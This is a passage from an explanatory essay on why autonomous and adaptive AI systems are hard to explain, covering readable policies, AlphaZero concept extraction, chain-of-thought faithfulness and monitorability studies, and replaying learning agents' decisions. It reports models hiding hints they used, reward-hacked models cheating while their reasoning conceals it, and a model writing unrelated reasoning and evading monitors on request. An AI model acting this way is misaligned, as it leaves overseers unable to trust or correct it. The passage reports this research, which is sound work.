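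In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a different subject, how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to say so and to describe the missing evidence in general terms. But it also reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge which is right without seeing it.

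## How autonomy and adaptability change access to a system's reasons

Autonomy and adaptability involve several factors that can change independently, so a case that combines them can't show which one makes a system harder to explain. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, combined long tasks, hundreds of cooperating agents and training that had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. A fair test of whether more autonomous and more adaptable systems are harder to explain would change one factor and keep the rest the same.

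| Factor | Fair test | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from human examples | Train the same network with and without human examples | The chess program AlphaZero learned without human games, but it has no twin that learned from them |
| Length of task | Give the same agent longer tasks of equal difficulty | OpenAI compared longer and shorter reasoning on the same tests |
| Number of agents | Add agents but keep the policies and tasks the same | Boggess and colleagues tried robot teams of different sizes, but the number of tasks changed too |
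| Training pressure | Train the same model on the same tasks with a different reward | Researchers did this with three language models |
| Learning after deployment | Run the same agent with fixed weights and with weights that keep changing | Researchers tested saved versions of a model from different stages of training |

Only the comparison for training pressure isolates its factor. The others give weaker evidence, and some of it points away from the claim.

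### Performance against readability

One way to avoid the problem is to use a policy that people can read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that a post hoc explanation can't match an opaque model everywhere, because the explanation could then replace the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and readers don't know which. She also disputes the common belief that readable models have to perform worse, at least when the data consists of meaningful quantities such as a person's age.

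Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, trained an image classifier to recognise shapes, then added a bright pixel to the corner of every test image with a certain label. Several standard explanation methods marked the pixel as important, although it had played no part in training. Tan and colleagues conclude that such methods partly work backwards from the model's output.

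That may be unfair to some of the methods. One of them hides parts of the image, much like the saliency maps for games, so it marks the pixel only if the model's output depends on it.

The usual reply to Rudin is that some tasks have no good policy short enough to read, but a huge decision tree doesn't prove that a task is one of them, because the policy may be much shorter in another form. Suppose an agent faces 20 switches and should turn left if an odd number of them are on. A decision tree has to test every switch on every path, so it needs 2²⁰ leaves, more than a million, even though the rule fits in one sentence.

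A counting argument partly supports the reply: there are far more possible policies for 20 switches than there are short descriptions, so most have no short description in any language. But the tasks people care about are not a random sample, so their policies may be easier to describe. Chess even has a perfect policy that is easy to state: follow every line of play to the end and choose the best. No computer could do this in a reasonable time, and it wouldn't tell a player why one move is better than another. A useful readable policy has to be practical to run as well as short.

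The number of published readable policies doesn't settle the dispute either, because some of them may be only partly readable. Of the 54 works that Saulières counts as learning a readable policy from the start, 20 use hierarchical policies, 12 use rules, 10 use decision trees, and the rest use graphs, equations or programs. In a hierarchical policy, one policy chooses among others that each handle part of the task. Researchers originally designed this arrangement to improve performance, and only 12 of the 20 hierarchical works focus on making the policy understandable. A label such as "open the door" makes the choice of subtask readable, but an opaque network may still decide how to move the arm.

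Rudin's position is strongest where the inputs already have meaning and someone has tried a readable policy. The surrogate trees for Pong, for example, received measurements such as the ball's position instead of the image. Nobody has a readable chess policy that plays as well as the best networks, so people have to look for reasons inside the networks.

### Chess ideas that didn't come from people

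DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses both to explore possible continuations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023).

They found candidate ideas, which they call concepts, as follows:

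1. They chose positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, separated by 75 rating points, preferred different moves. The ideas that matter in these positions probably appeared late in training.
2. In each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones that its search had considered.
3. They looked for a pattern in the network's activity that was stronger throughout the preferred continuation.

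For the third step, let *z*⁺ be the network's activity at step *t* of the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ its activity at the same step of a worse one. The concept is a list of weights *v* that solves

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ at every step } t$$

The first part favours lists in which most weights are zero. Suppose the activity at each step is a pair of numbers, (0.2, 0.5) and then (0.4, 0.3) in the preferred continuation, and (0.3, 0.1) and then (0.5, 0.2) in the worse one. The weights (0, 1) satisfy the condition because 0.5 is more than 0.1 and 0.3 is more than 0.2, whereas (1, 0) fails at the first step because 0.2 is less than 0.3. A list of zeros would also satisfy the condition as written, so the working method presumably requires a margin. The condition is reversed for plans that prevent something, such as the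 loss of a piece.

Most of these candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether a concept was teachable. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the right moves in the concept's positions, on some examples and then tested it on new ones. A concept passed only if this training improved the model more than training on random positions did. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

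The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the activity produced by AlphaZero's games than from that produced by human games. This eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the candidates survived both filters.

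The grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The puzzle counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and the study's design.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
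|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further, provoking a pawn move that weakened the opponent's position, then brought it back to the same square. After seeing the continuation, the grandmaster called the idea clever and could explain its point. The grandmaster had found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four puzzles for that concept, but found two in four new ones. With another concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed its move in one afterwards.

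All four players improved, but by only 11 puzzles in total, and one of them improved by a single puzzle. The new puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group studied ordinary positions. The players may also have learned something more general, such as that AlphaZero's answers tend to be unconventional. But in their comments on the new puzzles, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they had learned.

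As with the chess saliency maps, choosing the same move doesn't mean having the same reason for it. To test whether concepts influence AlphaZero, Schut and colleagues strengthened them in its network and found that this could improve its play in related puzzles. But they report this test for familiar chess themes, not for the new concepts.

The study shows that people can recover some usable ideas from a system that learned without human games. It can't show how much of AlphaZero's play is explainable, because the first filter kept only concepts that another network could learn quickly. It also doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out human games. Some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar style may come from its objective, for instance. Schut and colleagues point out that its training didn't penalise slow wins, while people often simplify a winning position to finish the game safely.

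### Reasons in writing

Reading a language model's chain of thought does not necessarily replace this kind of extraction, because the text may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Developers now train many language models to reason by reinforcement learning, and when the reward depends only on the answer, it does not require the reasoning text to be accurate.

Researchers can test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint it had used in 25% of cases, and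 DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

More recent studies often measure monitorability, which is how well a second model, the monitor, can tell from the chain of thought what influenced the first model or what it did. A common score is

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{share of real cases flagged} \times \text{share of other cases left alone}$$

A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that tosses a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The score measures what a reader can infer from the text, so a chain of thought can be monitorable without causing the answer.

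*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) tracked this score while two small models learned from rewards for correct answers. The table shows the average gain for some of the subjects the models trained on.

| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
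| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures are for the best version in the first 300 steps, which somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Even so, the effect of reinforcement learning on monitorability varies. Monitorability didn't reliably improve with performance, and scores were lower on harder test questions. Xiong and colleagues attribute most of the gains to more uniform responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to greater reliance on the written reasoning.

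### The same model with a different reward

A flawed reward can do more damage. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained pairs of models that differed only in their reward. One model in each pair received a reward for doing what the instructions asked, and the other for something else:

- In a writing task with a word limit, the flawed reward favoured exceeding the limit.
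- In a judging task with two equally good answers, it favoured the answer written by Google's Gemini over the one by Anthropic's Claude.
- In a programming task, it favoured solutions that passed some of the tests but not all.

A monitor then read each model's chain of thought, but not its final answer, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated goal. The table averages the results for three base models. "Cheating" means doing what the flawed reward favours. The last column shows how well the monitor could tell which reward a model had trained on.

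| Task | Cheating after correct reward | Cheating after flawed reward | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 0% | 100% | 0.32 |
| Judging | 0% | 98% | 0.02 |
| Programming | 14% | 62% | 0.17 |

The monitor flagged only 18% of the cheating runs on average. In the writing task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times the limit. Two of the scores are below 0.25, which a coin toss would get, because the monitor rarely raised an alarm. This doesn't mean that the honest models' reasoning looked more suspicious.

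This is the best evidence that training pressure itself can reduce access to reasons, since the models and tasks were otherwise the same. However, the flawed rewards were cruder than most accidental mistakes, and readers could have caught the overlong final answers by counting words. The reason for the extra length was missing from the text.

Yan and Hewitt reversed much of the loss. They had a language model describe what the reward seemed to favour, based on runs with different rewards, and included that description in the prompt during training. Monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure, and one model's reasoning included an explicit statement that it needed a faulty program. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) also reports that further training substantially restored monitorability in models whose developers had deliberately degraded it, and improved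 it in others.

### What newer models show

Results for the leading models have changed within a year. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measured whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models did well on both measures. But reasoning that contains everything needed can still omit something that influenced the answer, such as a hint, so these measures don't replace tests in which the influence is already known.

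OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of test. Depending on the test, a monitor had to determine whether a deliberate change, such as a hint, had affected the answer; which steps the model had used to solve a problem with few possible solutions; or whether the output had a certain property, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

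Astra's chains of thought scored lower than Sol's at most lengths, but the gap narrowed as they got longer. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so. In two sets of tests, the gap remained even when the chains of thought were long. In those tests, changing the input shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave a reason in its chain of thought that seemed independent of the change. But Astra's actions and final answers revealed more than Sol's did, partly because the answers more often cited what had influenced them.

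These results suggest that longer tasks can make a system's reasons either easier or harder to find. In OpenAI's tests, longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A longer task also leaves more text to read, as the transcripts from July 2026 show. It may also be more difficult, and greater difficulty lowered monitorability in the tests by Xiong and colleagues.

A different test measured whether models could control how they wrote their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. For chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. When told to think about something other than a trivia question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly, and the text contained none of the reasoning behind the answer. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at avoiding detection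 when told to, though apparently not on tasks that Astra could only solve by reasoning in writing.

A model's design, as well as its training, can affect how easily its reasoning can be monitored. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a looped transformer, a network that passes information through the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more computation without producing text. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the approach further. But an unusual design doesn't always make a model harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that DiffusionGemma, which drafts and revises many words at once, is about as monitorable as a conventional counterpart, although the researchers suspect that it sometimes reasons in ways the text doesn't show.

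OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to examine a model other than reading its chain of thought. One option is to test its internal activity, but this requires access to the version of the model that made the decision, which may no longer exist if the model keeps learning.

### When the policy has changed

Suppose the delivery robot from earlier keeps learning after its owner installs it. On Monday, it gives a value of 0.6 to waiting at the doorway and 0.5 to driving on, so it waits. No other robot comes, and the learning algorithm moves the value of waiting a tenth of the way towards 0, to 0.54. Another fruitless wait lowers it to 0.486, which is less than the value of driving on, so the robot drives on the next time. An investigator who puts it in front of the same doorway on Friday will find that it doesn't wait, because the fruitless waiting that made people ask about the decision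 also lowered the value that had led the robot to wait.

Tests of explanations can go out of date in the same way. Monitorability changed over a few hundred training steps in the models that Xiong and colleagues studied, so a good result for one version would be weak evidence about a later one.

To replay a past decision, an investigator needs more than a recording of what the robot did:

- A snapshot of the network's weights from the moment of the decision.
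- The agent's memory at that moment, such as the activity that the Sokoban network carries from one move to the next, or the full text that a language model had in front of it.
- Everything the agent observed, exactly as it arrived, including messages from other agents.
- The random seed, which is the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices, and a record of how far through the sequence the program was.
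- The version of the software and the type of hardware. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total and occasionally a different action.

If the last snapshot is older than the decision, the investigator also has to repeat the learning that happened between them. As with rebuilding a belief map, this requires every experience in order, the learning algorithm's settings, and any running averages it keeps. If there are several agents, their logs also need a common clock.

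Saving a snapshot after every update can take a lot of space. At four bytes each, the Sokoban network's 1.29 million weights take up about 5 megabytes, so a million snapshots would need about 5 terabytes. The largest language models are many thousands of times bigger than this network. Occasional snapshots with a complete log between them would often take less space, but one missing entry could make the replay differ from what happened. The owner of a small readable policy could more easily store every version and see which rule changed.

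An investigator with a series of snapshots can show each version the same doorway and find out when the robot began to wait. Schut and colleagues similarly used saved versions of AlphaZero to find positions where its play depended on what it learned late in training. The investigator can also alter the robot's observations or edit its network, as researchers did with the Sokoban agents. Investigators could do none of this with the main model in the 2026 attack because OpenAI had deactivated it.

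A perfect replay only reproduces the decision. It would show the robot waiting on Monday, but the investigator would have to run further experiments to learn whether it was waiting for another robot or out of habit. The recorded observations also don't show what would have happened if the robot had driven on, because other robots and people might have reacted differently.

Tracing a robot's decision to a particular experience is harder still. An investigator could delete one morning from the robot's log and repeat the learning on the rest. But a robot that had missed that morning might have acted differently in the afternoon, so the rest of the log may include experiences it would not have had. Letting the robot gather new experiences instead requires a simulator of the building and everyone in it.
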